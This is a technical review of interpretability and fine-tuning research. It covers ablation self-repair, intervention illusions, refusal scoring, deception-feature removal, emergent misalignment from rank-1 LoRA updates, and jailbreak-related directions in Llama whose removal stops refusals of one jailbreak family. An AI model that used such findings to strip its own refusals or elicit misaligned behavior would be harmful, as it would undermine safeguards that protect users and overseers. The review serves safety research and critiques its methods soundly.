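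This compensation is called self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) described it in *The Hydra Effect*. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time in a 7-billion-weight model. At middle layers, changes in later parts of the network restored about 70% of the lost support for the model's preferred next token. A removal test can therefore miss most of a layer's contribution.

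In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same effect for individual attention heads on ordinary text. The amount of repair varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the model predicted the next token better without the head.

Some self-repair comes from rescaling, without any backup component. Before a model predicts a token, it divides its final activation by a number proportional to the activation's length. If the activation is (6, 8), its length is 10, and dividing by the length gives (0.6, 0.8). If removing a head leaves (3, 4), the length is 5, and the result is still (0.6, 0.8). Real repairs are usually partial. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for 30% of the effect.

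Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) offer another explanation in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that the compensating components are already working against a component before it is removed. For example, if one neuron adds 5 to the score of an answer and a later neuron responds by subtracting 2, the net contribution is 3. Removing the first neuron also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by 3 instead of 5, even though no backup has switched on.

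The experiment used four models that judged whether statements were true. Of 81 later components, 52 worked against the main neurons and 16 reinforced them. The size of each response was roughly proportional to the change in the main neurons, as long as activations stayed in their normal range. The experiment didn't cover refusal, and it doesn't rule out dormant backups elsewhere.

Ahmad and colleagues also show that different ways of removing a neuron remove different amounts of its signal. They measure the amount left as a dose:

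dose = 2 × (new value − midpoint) / (normal value − opposite value)

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 for a true statement and 2 for its false counterpart, so the midpoint is 4. Leaving the activation at 6 is a dose of 1, setting it to 4 removes the signal (a dose of 0), and setting it to 2 reverses the signal (a dose of −1). Setting it to zero is a dose of −2, which pushes the model toward "false" harder than the false statement does. Two teams that "remove" the same neuron, one by zeroing it and the other by setting it to an average value, could therefore get quite different results.

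### An intervention can work through an unused path

Changing part of an activation can produce a combination that never occurs on ordinary inputs. Suppose that normal activations lie within a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal, but taking one coordinate from each can give (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common kinds of intervention can push activations outside their normal range. These shifts are harmless if they don't affect what later layers compute, but they can also activate a path that ordinary inputs never use.

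The risk is greatest when the change is extreme, as when Lim and colleagues gave deception features strengths below zero, their normal minimum.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show how a misleading success can happen in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Their toy network copies a number x to its output using three hidden units:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3 = x

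Normally, only unit 3 carries the signal. Unit 1 varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and unit 2 could affect the output but is always zero. Suppose the input is 1, and a researcher copies in the activation for an input of 5, but only along the diagonal between units 1 and 2. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The intervention works perfectly, although it leaves unit 3 unchanged.

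They found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model chooses between two names. Copying activations along one trained direction in an MLP erased 47% of the model's preference for the right name, while copying all of the MLP's activations strengthened the preference by 8%. After they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the MLP's output, copying along the remaining part erased 13.5% of the preference.

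Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the definition can count even sensible explanations as illusions, and that the observed cases result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and tested their directions. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels are partly arbitrary in the toy network, because rotating its axes can make the "illusory" direction look like the genuine one.

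In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) propose a check that avoids this dispute. For small changes, the effect of a whole activation is approximately the effect of one part plus the effect of the rest. If the whole moves a score by 10 and one part moves it by 30, the rest must move it by about −20, so the part's larger effect doesn't show that it represents the concept more cleanly than the whole does.

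In experiments where Qwen 2.5 0.5B classified movie reviews, a trained direction changed the answer three times as much as copying the whole activation did. Training the direction to match the effect of the whole activation, instead of to produce the largest possible effect, removed most of the excess in these experiments. The same comparison would be useful for the refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues trained, since their training also rewarded changes in the output. The difference in means is less prone to this problem because it is computed from activations alone, although researchers may still choose among several candidate directions based on their effects.

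In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how often unused paths explain a successful intervention. They planted hidden paths in four models, made sure the paths were inactive on ordinary test prompts, and then trained directions to change the models' answers. On a pronoun task, 81% to 100% of the successes depended mainly on planted paths when these paths pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. The altered activation's distance from normal activations didn't reliably identify these cases.

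Such unused paths seem to be rarer in unmodified models. Liu and Chen found signs of them in at most 0.8% of successful interventions in GPT-2 and the Pythia models. In Qwen 2.5 7B, they found signs in about 30% on a grammar task, but only when they kept the search from using the genuine direction. These figures may be too low because their test can miss unused paths that keep every neuron in its normal range.

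### Refusal rates depend on how researchers score replies

Many refusal studies count a reply as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase. *INSEP* (2026) describes one such test, which looks for 23 phrases in the first 150 characters. A reply that begins "I'm sorry you're going through this" and then answers the question would count as a refusal. Gibberish counts as an answer, and so would a reply that changes the subject.

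*INSEP* uses a language model to judge separately whether the reply refuses, whether it is coherent, and whether it directly attempts the request. This prevents a damaged model from being mistaken for a compliant one.

Researchers often measure the quality of a scoring method with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

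Li and colleagues compared phrase matching and a GPT-4 judge with one person's labels for 100 replies per model. Phrase matching had a kappa of 0.70 to 0.93, depending on the model, and the GPT-4 judge had 0.88 to 0.98. Phrase matching can therefore be adequate for one model and poor for another, which makes comparisons between models risky.

Language models used as judges can also disagree with one another. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), two judges agreed on 89.1% of replies, but their kappa was only 0.62. These figures imply that the judges would have agreed on about 71% by chance, probably because most replies fell into the same category. The paper also reports that refusals vary with the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the replies are. A footprint based on one reply per prompt includes some of this noise.

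*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports more reassuring results for a specialized judge. The judge's agreement with the consensus of two human raters on 97 replies had a kappa of 0.90. Of 67 replies the judge had counted as harmful, the raters found only 4 incoherent. Judges could count incoherent replies as harmful much more often in experiments that damage the model more.

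### Does deception grow back after removal?

Kapelko (2025) tried to remove deception repeatedly in *Cyclic Ablation*. The model was DistilGPT-2, which has only 82 million weights. He used GPT-4 to write 1,000 truthful and 1,000 deceptive statements, then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of two MLP layers. He scored each feature as follows:

score = highest activation on deceptive statements / average activation on truthful statements

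In each of ten cycles, he removed up to 50 of the highest-scoring features and then trained the model for five rounds on deceptive statements alone. The deception score dropped after each removal and recovered during training. Meanwhile, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose from about 41.5 to 56.5.

Kapelko concludes that deception is distributed across the network and tied to general language ability. The experiment shows that the model can relearn deception, but it doesn't establish this conclusion, because training on deceptive text would probably teach a model to produce it even if every component that originally produced it were gone.

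Perplexity rose mainly during the retraining, so the narrow training data could explain much of the damage. Giving an intact copy the same training would test this. Kapelko acknowledges that removing random features would have been a useful control.

The score is also a weak measure of deception. Suppose a feature activates at 1 on average for both kinds of statement but reaches 10 on a single deceptive one. It scores 10, although it may have responded to one unusual word. And for such a small model, a false statement may reflect ignorance rather than an intent to mislead.

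### Are there hallucination neurons?

Gao and colleagues (2025) reported that a tiny set of neurons predicts and influences hallucination, and linked the same neurons to sycophancy. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) re-examined the claim in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, using three sets of questions with Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of it. They asked each question ten times and kept only the questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. They then trained a classifier that used as few neurons as possible.

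The classifier needed only two to nine of the 348,160 MLP neurons, and its AUROC ranged from 0.61 to 0.97, so the prediction result held up. The researchers then ran five checks on whether these neurons were special.

| Check | Warning sign | Result for Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | More than about 30% of the selected neurons | 19 of 22 neurons |
| Average IoU when they resampled the training data | Below 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.69 |
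| Overlap with the top neurons of a classifier that spreads its weights | Below 50% | 0% to 25% |
| Comparison with zeroing random neurons (trivia questions) | No larger effect than random neurons | Accuracy of 47.2%, against 48.2% for random neurons and 49.6% intact |
| Overlap between question sets | IoU near zero | 0 to 0.29, with no neuron in all three |

One would expect these results if many neurons carry the same information. Suppose two neurons always have identical activations. A classifier trained to use few neurons will keep only one of them, and small changes in the data can determine which. Two runs could then find the same signal but have an IoU of zero. Some of the variation in refusal regions could have a similar cause.

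The evidence that these neurons influence hallucination is weaker than Cavus and colleagues suggest. Zeroing them lowered accuracy on trivia questions by 2.4 points, though it should have raised accuracy if the neurons caused hallucinations. Zeroing random neurons lowered it by 1.4 points. Doubling the selected neurons' activations also lowered accuracy slightly. In MedGemma, both zeroing and doubling reduced accuracy too. Mild general damage to the models would explain these results, and the researchers say they can't rule it out because they didn't test the models' other abilities.

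### What a credible estimate needs

Researchers can check for most of these problems with additional experiments:

- Remove random parts of the same size from the same layers, and also unselected parts that closely correlate with the selected ones.
- Repeat the selection with datasets from several sources. Report how much of each region belongs to the common core, and do the same for harmless datasets.
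- Search again after removing a part, then remove any backups together with it.
- Try more than one replacement value, and check whether the new activations stay in their normal range.
- Compare the effect of a trained direction with that of copying the whole activation.
- Generate several replies per prompt, score refusal and coherence separately, and have people check a sample.
- Test ordinary abilities after every intervention.
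- If the experiment involves retraining, give an intact copy of the model the same training.

So far, no estimate for refusal, sycophancy or deception includes all of these controls. Random removals and a second dataset would be a sensible start, since a team can run both with its existing code.

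## How small a weight update can produce a safety-relevant behavior?

A weight update as small as rank 1 can teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and another can make it give harmful answers on subjects it was never trained on. These experiments mostly show that a small update can bring out a behavior when the model already has much of what the behavior requires, so a small update doesn't imply that the behavior occupies little of the network.

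### Training in a random subspace

One measure of an update's size is intrinsic dimension, which *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018) defined for neural networks. Ordinary training can adjust each of a model's D weights separately. To measure intrinsic dimension, researchers instead pick d random directions in the space of weights and train only how far to move along each one:

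new weights = starting weights + z₁p₁ + z₂p₂ + … + z_d p_d

Each p is a fixed random list of D numbers, and training can change only the z's. The researchers repeat the training with larger values of d until the model does well enough, usually 90% as well as when every weight can change. The smallest d that works is the intrinsic dimension.

Suppose a model has three weights, all starting at 0, and solves its task whenever they add up to 6. Adding 3 times the random direction (1, 2, −1) gives (3, 6, −3), which solves the task. The intrinsic dimension is therefore 1, even though all three weights changed and the task depends on all of them. If the task instead requires only that the first weight equal 6, adding 6 times the same direction solves it, so the intrinsic dimension is again 1. Intrinsic dimension reflects how many conditions training has to satisfy, not how many weights the task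 depends on.

Pretrained language models have very low intrinsic dimensions on some tasks, meaning that they can learn those tasks when very few numbers are trained. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model with over 100 million weights, by training only 200 numbers. The model reached 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The paper also found that pretraining lowers the intrinsic dimension, and that larger models tend to have lower values.

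*Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similar pattern. A small pretrained language model needed about 1,800 to 2,600 trainable numbers, equal to 0.43% to 0.62% of the number of adjustable weights it had. Small networks trained from scratch needed 14% to 32%. The networks also had different designs, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap.

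These figures aren't true minimums. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on the training algorithm and on how large a drop in performance researchers tolerate. In its experiments, keeping only a network's largest weights and then training those often worked well with fewer trainable parameters than a random subspace required.

### How many numbers does a LoRA update contain?

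LoRA doesn't restrict training to random directions. It learns which directions to use, but limits how many there can be. For a matrix W with m rows and n columns,

new matrix = W + BA

where B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. W stays frozen. The product BA has a rank of at most r, and the two small matrices together contain r(m + n) numbers, as *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) explains.

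A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. A rank-1 update to it can be stored as 4,096 + 4,096 = 8,192 numbers, or 0.05% as many, and a rank-8 update as 65,536, or 0.4%. A rank-1 update to all seven large matrices in every layer of Llama 3 8B requires about 2.6 million numbers, or 0.03% of the model's parameter count.

A small update, like deleting ranks, can change every entry of the matrix. The rank-1 update is defined by only 8,192 numbers, but it usually changes all 16.8 million weights.

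*LoRA* (2021) reports that its method cut the number of trained weights 10,000-fold for the 175-billion-weight GPT-3. The method matched or outperformed full fine-tuning on GPT-3 and three smaller models. Because LoRA trains so few weights, it is convenient for testing how few trained weights a behavior needs.

### Small updates that make models safer

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, tried to give LoRA a better starting point using a sparse autoencoder. They found the autoencoder's features whose average strength differed most between safe and unsafe replies. They used PCA to reduce those features' decoder directions to a few main directions, set these as the starting values of LoRA's B matrix, and trained the update on about 11,500 examples of safe behavior.

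The table shows the share of replies to adversarial prompts that a language model judged safe.

| Method | Share of weights trained | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 0% | 52.8% | 57.6% | 62.0% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 0% | 88.0% | 94.2% | 90.6% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 0.19% to 0.24% | 87.6% | 92.4% | 92.0% |
| LoRA with dictionary directions | 0.19% to 0.24% | 96.8% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
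| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 89.2% | 92.2% | 92.8% |

The dictionary directions clearly helped, since ordinary LoRA trained the same number of weights and did worse. But the 0.19% figure excludes the information used to choose those directions, which came from a dictionary of about 16,000 features and a large set of labeled replies.

The second row is the best reason not to treat 0.19% as the share of the network that safe behavior occupies. Adding safety instructions to the prompt changed no weights, yet in Gemma 2 9B it produced more safe replies than either ordinary LoRA or full fine-tuning. By the same measure, safe behavior would occupy 0% of the network, but the model could already recognize and decline many harmful requests before fine-tuning, and the instructions made it do so more often.

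The safety scores also count some replies as safe that aren't refusals. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to smuggle drugs and the trained model answers, "Who is your favorite superhero?" The reply is harmless, but it shows confusion more than a decision to refuse.

The share of weights trained is uncertain. The paper reports 0.21%, but its settings list a rank-16 update to one attention matrix in each of five layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, that would be 16 × 8,192 × 5 = 655,360 parameters, or 0.008% of the model.

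In Gemma 2 2B, safety rose from 86.2% at rank 1 to a peak of 96.8% at rank 16, then fell to 92.4% at rank 32. By contrast, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, found that rank 1 was enough. They trained three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion weights to refuse harmful requests. LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and preserved more of their ability in math, science and coding.

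In the 14-billion-weight model, restricting the rank-1 update to one of the three MLP matrices in 16 of the 48 layers caused little or no loss. By the LoRA formula, this update contains about 303,000 numbers, or 0.002% of the model. Full fine-tuning for the same purpose made changes with an effective rank of roughly 40 to 100 in most layers. The size of an update therefore depends heavily on the training method, even when the resulting behavior is similar.

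The two results on rank are less contradictory than they appear, because Wang, Ma and colleagues updated only four layers of Gemma 2 2B. A rank-1 update in 16 layers and a rank-4 update in four layers both have ranks that sum to 16 across layers. A rank is hard to interpret without knowing how many matrices it applies to. The models, training data and judges also differed.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman were also looking for the best balance between safety and reasoning, not for the smallest update that produces refusals. In a simplified linear model, they proved that unnecessary ranks can damage an earlier ability:

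largest possible damage ≈ unneeded ranks / effective dimension of the earlier ability

A damage of 1 means the model does no better than if it had never learned the ability. With 15 unneeded ranks, the limit on damage is about 0.13 for an ability with an effective dimension of 118.5, but 0.97 for one with 15.5. The researchers suggest that reasoning tolerates LoRA well because it is high-dimensional. Consistent with this, LoRA no longer offered a good balance in a 1.5-billion-weight model whose main ability was following instructions. However, they didn't measure the dimension of either ability, and the models also differed in size.

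### Does a higher rank make misalignment broader?

In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. For example, a model trained on code with hidden security flaws may praise extremist politics. In 2025, Turner and colleagues produced this effect with a single rank-1 LoRA update. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues reproduced it in Qwen 2.5 14B by training on risky financial advice. A rank-1 update to one MLP matrix in that model has 18,944 numbers, equal to about 0.0001% of the model's weight count.

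A rank-1 update can produce this behavior, but Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found that larger updates produced it less strongly in Qwen 2.5 32B. They trained the model on 6,000 examples of insecure code and sampled 800 replies to eight questions unrelated to code.

| Rank of the update | Misaligned replies | Misaligned share of coherent prose replies |
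|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% |

The last column matters because models with higher-rank updates often replied with code, which can't express a misaligned opinion. Misalignment fell at higher ranks even among the prose replies. Full fine-tuning on the same examples produced only 0.3% misalignment over four runs.

Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank update has too little capacity to encode a separate mechanism for writing insecure code, so training uses an existing direction in the model associated with a generally misaligned character. A larger update can encode the narrow skill without activating that character.

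But rank also affects how much the model learns in training. Every rank-64 update fit the training examples better than every rank-1 update, and at the lowest learning rate the rank-1 update learned nothing. The researchers therefore interpret the trend as "a dose effect rather than as rank alone." The amount learned can't explain everything, though, because full fine-tuning fit the examples less closely than LoRA and caused almost no broad misalignment.

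The trend also comes from one run at each rank, and repeated runs can vary a lot. When Drake and Eberstadt trained the rank-32 update with five random seeds, four runs produced broad misalignment and the fifth had a misalignment rate of 0.12%, the same as a model trained on secure code. The drop from 10.4% to 1.3% is large, but the differences between neighboring ranks could easily be noise.

In the 14-billion- and 7-billion-weight versions of Qwen 2.5, misalignment after training on insecure code stayed at about 2% or less at every rank. Both models did become misaligned after other kinds of training. Rao and colleagues saw clear misalignment in the 14-billion-weight model after training on financial advice, and Drake and Eberstadt saw about 24% in the 7-billion-weight model after full fine-tuning on bad medical advice.

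*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) found that misalignment rose as rank increased from 4 to 16 to 128, in tests with insecure code, bad medical advice and sycophantic examples. The model's internal state moved in about the same direction at each rank. These tests also used one run per setting. Together, the studies show that a rank of 1 can be enough for broad misalignment, but they don't establish whether a higher rank increases or reduces it.

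Rao and colleagues also questioned how robust the phenomenon is. They trained a model on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. At first, 40 good examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and it did not return when the bad training resumed. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After the team matched their lengths, the second round of bad training made the model misaligned again, so the lasting effect had come largely from the difference in length.

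Rao and colleagues also failed to reproduce a sudden turn in the LoRA weights that Turner and colleagues had linked to the onset of misalignment. A turn appeared once, but it didn't coincide with the change in behavior and didn't recur in later rounds. Rao and colleagues don't dispute that a rank-1 update can cause broad misalignment, but their results cast doubt on claims about how suddenly it appears and how easily further training removes it.

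### Thirteen numbers for math problems

The smallest updates come from training on mathematics. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, February 2026) trained Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 7.6 billion weights, to solve the school word problems in the GSM8K test. Its method, TinyLoRA, freezes the components of each weight matrix that have the largest singular values. A short list of trained numbers, passed through fixed random matrices, determines how to recombine those components. Many weight matrices share one list, so a few numbers can change weights throughout the model.

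With reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct final answers, training 13 numbers raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. With supervised training, in which the model imitates written solutions, accuracy reached 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. Supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

The gain on GSM8K may be only about 4 points, because elsewhere the paper lists the model's score before training as 88.2%, a figure from an earlier study. The results on a wider set of six math tests are more convincing. Training 13 numbers raised average accuracy from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the improvement from training every weight, which raised it to 55.2%.

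Morris and colleagues think supervised training needs larger updates than reinforcement learning because the model has to learn the wording and layout of a written solution as well as the method. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends only on whether the answer is right. The same may be true of refusal. Wang, Ma and colleagues used supervised training, as did Xue and Mirzasoleiman, so part of each update may have gone into copying the phrasing of the example replies.

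Thirteen numbers can't contain the arithmetic and reading comprehension that these problems require. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only needed to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. Llama models improved less from tiny updates, and barely at all with fewer than five trained numbers. Qwen may have improved more because its pretraining data included similar problems. If so, the size of the update needed depends on what the model learned earlier, and a model that learned less would need a larger one.

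### Eliciting a behavior and storing it

Eliciting a behavior means getting a model to use an ability it already has, while teaching one means adding an ability it lacks. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that an ability a model never shows may be dormant or absent, and that standard measures of fine-tuning don't cleanly separate the two cases.

Several results suggest that many small updates mostly elicit abilities the model already has, rather than teach new ones. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can close up to half the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, while closing 95% of the gap takes thousands to tens of thousands of weights. Randomly chosen weights are unlikely to be where an ability is stored, so this result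 suggests that training many different sets of weights can elicit the same ability.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures, in bytes, how much information it takes to elicit a capability from a model. It defines a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score, where the program can use the pretrained model without counting the model's size. For math, translation and following instructions, a program of a few kilobytes could be enough. After pretraining alone, strong performance often took megabytes or even gigabytes, but after further training it took less than a kilobyte. This drop of at least a thousandfold is not evidence that the part of the network doing the translation shrank by nearly as much.

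Pretraining also seems to affect how far misalignment spreads. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained a small model from scratch on artificial tasks, each with one answer labeled aligned and another labeled misaligned. They then fine-tuned it to give the misaligned answer on one task in one domain. Misalignment spread further to other domains when the model had learned the task well before fine-tuning. For a hard task, it also spread further when more of the pretraining data was misaligned. The experiment used six tasks and replaced harmful text with meaningless symbols, so the result is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that narrow training draws on what a model has already learned.

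A weight update can be much smaller than the part of the network that the resulting behavior depends on. For example, suppose 1,000 neurons can already produce flattering replies. Changing a single weight could connect them to a neuron that detects the user's opinion, and the resulting flattery would depend on those 1,000 neurons.

An update can also be larger than the footprint. Suppose a model refuses whenever neuron R fires, but nothing yet activates R. Training then changes 50 other neurons so that each recognizes one kind of harmful request and activates R. Disabling R would stop every refusal, so the smallest disruption that removes the behavior is one neuron, which the update didn't change.

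The size of an update therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on how much of the network a behavior occupies. It is still worth measuring because it helps show how easily someone could change a model's behavior. A person with little data or computing power may be able to bring out a dormant dangerous ability.

Researchers have to apply the small update and then run removal tests on the rest of the network to learn what an elicited behavior depends on. Drake and Eberstadt did something close to this with their misalignment direction. Projecting it out of a model trained on openly harmful advice cut misaligned replies from 21% to 10%. Adding it to a model that shared only its pretraining with the source raised misaligned replies to 2.8%, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The direction therefore has some effect even without the harmful training, but removing it left about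 half of the trained model's misalignment in place.

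## Does safety fine-tuning change how much of the network is involved?

A small update can produce refusal, but its size doesn't show whether refusal then depends on more of the network than before. Finding out would require measuring this the same way before and after training. Existing studies address the question indirectly, by measuring how safety training shifts a model's activations, which directions its weight changes use, and how refusal decays when training continues. Safety training clearly affects all three, but the evidence doesn't establish that refusal comes to depend on more or less of the network.

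### What would count as a change?

Suppose refusal depends on 3.0% of a model's weights before safety fine-tuning and 3.4% afterward. That looks like growth. But suppose a copy of the model trained for just as long on cooking questions reaches 3.3%, and repeated measurements of any one model differ by up to 0.2 points. Training of any kind then explains 0.3 of the 0.4 points, and the remaining 0.1 is smaller than the noise. A convincing result therefore needs:

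- the same model before and after training, measured with the same test
- a control copy that gets an equal amount of training without safety data
- several datasets and random seeds
- a difference between the two trained copies that is larger than the noise.

The noise could be substantial, since different sets of harmful prompts pick out partly different weights even in a single model.

The first requirement is hard to meet because a model fresh from pretraining seldom refuses, so a removal test has little refusal to remove. Researchers can instead give more safety training to a model that already refuses, or transplant weights between aligned and unaligned versions of the same model, as Zong and colleagues did. The first approach measures how further training refines refusal, while the second measures what safety training changed.

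### One large direction and several small ones

In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) took the first approach with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They trained it on 1,300 harmful prompts and 1,300 harmless ones. Many of the harmful prompts were disguised with known jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a refusal). The model's average harmfulness score on jailbreak prompts fell from 0.65 to 0.05.

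At each layer, they looked for the linear formula that best turns the old activations into the new ones:

activation after training ≈ W × activation before training + b

If training had changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I, so W − I describes the change. Pan and colleagues applied SVD to W − I and called the resulting space of shifts the safety residual space. Its effective rank is the smallest number of components whose squared singular values add up to a chosen share of the total.

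For example, suppose an activation has one coordinate for harm and one for role-play, and training multiplies the first by 3 and the second by 1.5. The singular values of W − I are 2 and 0.5, and their squares are 4 and 0.25. The first component accounts for 94% of their sum, so the effective rank is 1 with a threshold of 90% and 2 with a threshold of 95%.

With supervised training, the effective rank was 1 in the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20, and fell back to 1 at the last layer. With DPO, it kept rising through the last layer. The training method alone can therefore change the effective rank. A possible reason, given in the appendix, is that supervised training taught the model to label prompts as safe or unsafe, while DPO taught it to write whole replies. Because labeling has only two possible answers, it could easily require just one direction at the last layer.

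The largest component, which the team calls the dominant direction, predicted refusals well in the later layers. Removing it at layer 25 ended the trained model's refusals. The smaller components at layer 14 responded to features of particular jailbreaks:

- One responded to words such as "imagine" and "hypothetical", and worked slightly against refusal.
- One responded to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play jailbreaks, and worked slightly in favor of refusal.
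- One responded to a demand that the reply begin with a cheerful offer of help. Removing it stopped the model from refusing one family of jailbreaks and left its refusals of the others intact.

The removal result is the best evidence that a smaller direction has its own function. The word lists are weaker evidence because the published ones come from a single handcrafted prompt, but another experiment also suggests that the model had learned the wording of the jailbreaks. After training on 80 examples of each type, it still answered 42% of harmful prompts reworded to avoid the words it associated with refusal, versus at most 12% for each of the four ordinary jailbreaks in the same comparison.

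Judged by the four criteria, this study has a matched pair of models, but the "before" model had already been through Meta's safety training. The study has no control copy trained on something else, such as cooking questions, and that training might also produce one large direction and several small ones. The detailed geometric results come from one model.

The training set is also too small to determine W. Each row of W has 4,096 numbers to fit, but there are only about 2,600 prompts, with one activation per prompt at each layer. Many different matrices would fit the data perfectly, so the effective rank depends partly on which one the fitting method produces.

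### Do safety updates have directions of their own?

*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah et al., 2025) examines changes in weights instead of activations. Some defenses assume that safety training writes to its own subspace of each weight matrix, which developers can protect by filtering later updates. The paper tests this assumption in five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion weights.

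They subtracted the weights of each pretrained model from those of its aligned version and used SVD to find the output directions that alignment had changed most. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on 20,000 math problems, and separately on 4,000 harmful answers. To measure how much of each new update Δ lay along the top alignment directions, they computed

energy-kept ratio = |PΔ|² / |Δ|²

where P projects onto those directions and |Δ|² is the sum of the squared entries of Δ. If an update has rows (3, 0) and (0, 4), and P keeps only the first row, the ratio is 9/25, or 36%.

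A random quarter of the directions would keep about 25% of an update on average. The top alignment directions kept no more of the math update or the harmful one than random directions would. The changes from later training therefore weren't concentrated in the directions that alignment had changed most.

But the part of an update along those directions had an unusually large effect on behavior. The table shows how much of each update's full effect the researchers got when they kept only a quarter of its directions. These shares are calculated from their scores, which measure math accuracy for the math update and harmfulness from 1 to 5 for the harmful one.

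| Model | Math effect, top directions | Math effect, random directions | Harmful effect, top directions | Harmful effect, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35% | 17% | 39% | 20% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 12% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions amplify useful and harmful learning alike, so they aren't specific to safety. Results from the two smallest models support this well. In the three larger models, the advantage over random directions was 20 to 31 points for harmful learning and at most 10 points for math, which hints that the directions matter more for safety. This evidence is weak because the full math update raised accuracy by only 7 to 11 points in those models, so a one-point rounding error would shift a share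 of that gain by 9 to 14 points.

The team also trained models on a mixture of 80% math and 20% harmful examples, then filtered the top alignment directions out of the update. Math performance fell along with harmfulness, and the filter was no more selective at removing harm than a random filter.

To look for a safety subspace elsewhere, they compared the main directions of different updates:

subspace overlap = (sum of squared dot products between the two sets of directions) / (size of the smaller set)

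The score is 1 if one subspace contains the other and 0 if every direction in one is perpendicular to every direction in the other. The floor of a room and one of its walls share one line, so their overlap is 1/2. That is lower than the 2/3 expected for two random planes in three dimensions, so the score is meaningful only when compared with its chance level, which is the dimension of the larger subspace divided by the dimension of the whole space.

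If safety had its own subspace, the alignment update and the harmful update should both use it, since the first adds safety and the second removes it. Every pair of updates overlapped more than expected by chance, but the alignment and harmful updates were not the most similar pair in any of the five models. The math and harmful updates were usually more alike. The researchers made their own safety update by training pretrained models on safe answers, and it was closest to the math update. The results also held for one model trained with DPO.

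This study comes closer to the criteria than Pan and colleagues' does, with five models, random subspaces as controls and a fine-tune without safety data. But the math dataset was five times the size of the harmful one, which could affect the overlap. The math and harmful updates also started from the same aligned model and used the same training settings, which may explain some of their similarity, whereas the alignment update came from a company's much longer training. The study's own safety update lowered Llama 2 7B's harmfulness score only from 4.27 to 3.54, compared with 1.74 for Meta's aligned version. The tables give one score per setting, with no spread across seeds.

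### How both findings can hold

Pan and colleagues asked which directions safety training shifts, while Ponkshe and colleagues asked whether any subspace is used only for safety. Their answers don't conflict, because a direction can control refusal and also serve other purposes.

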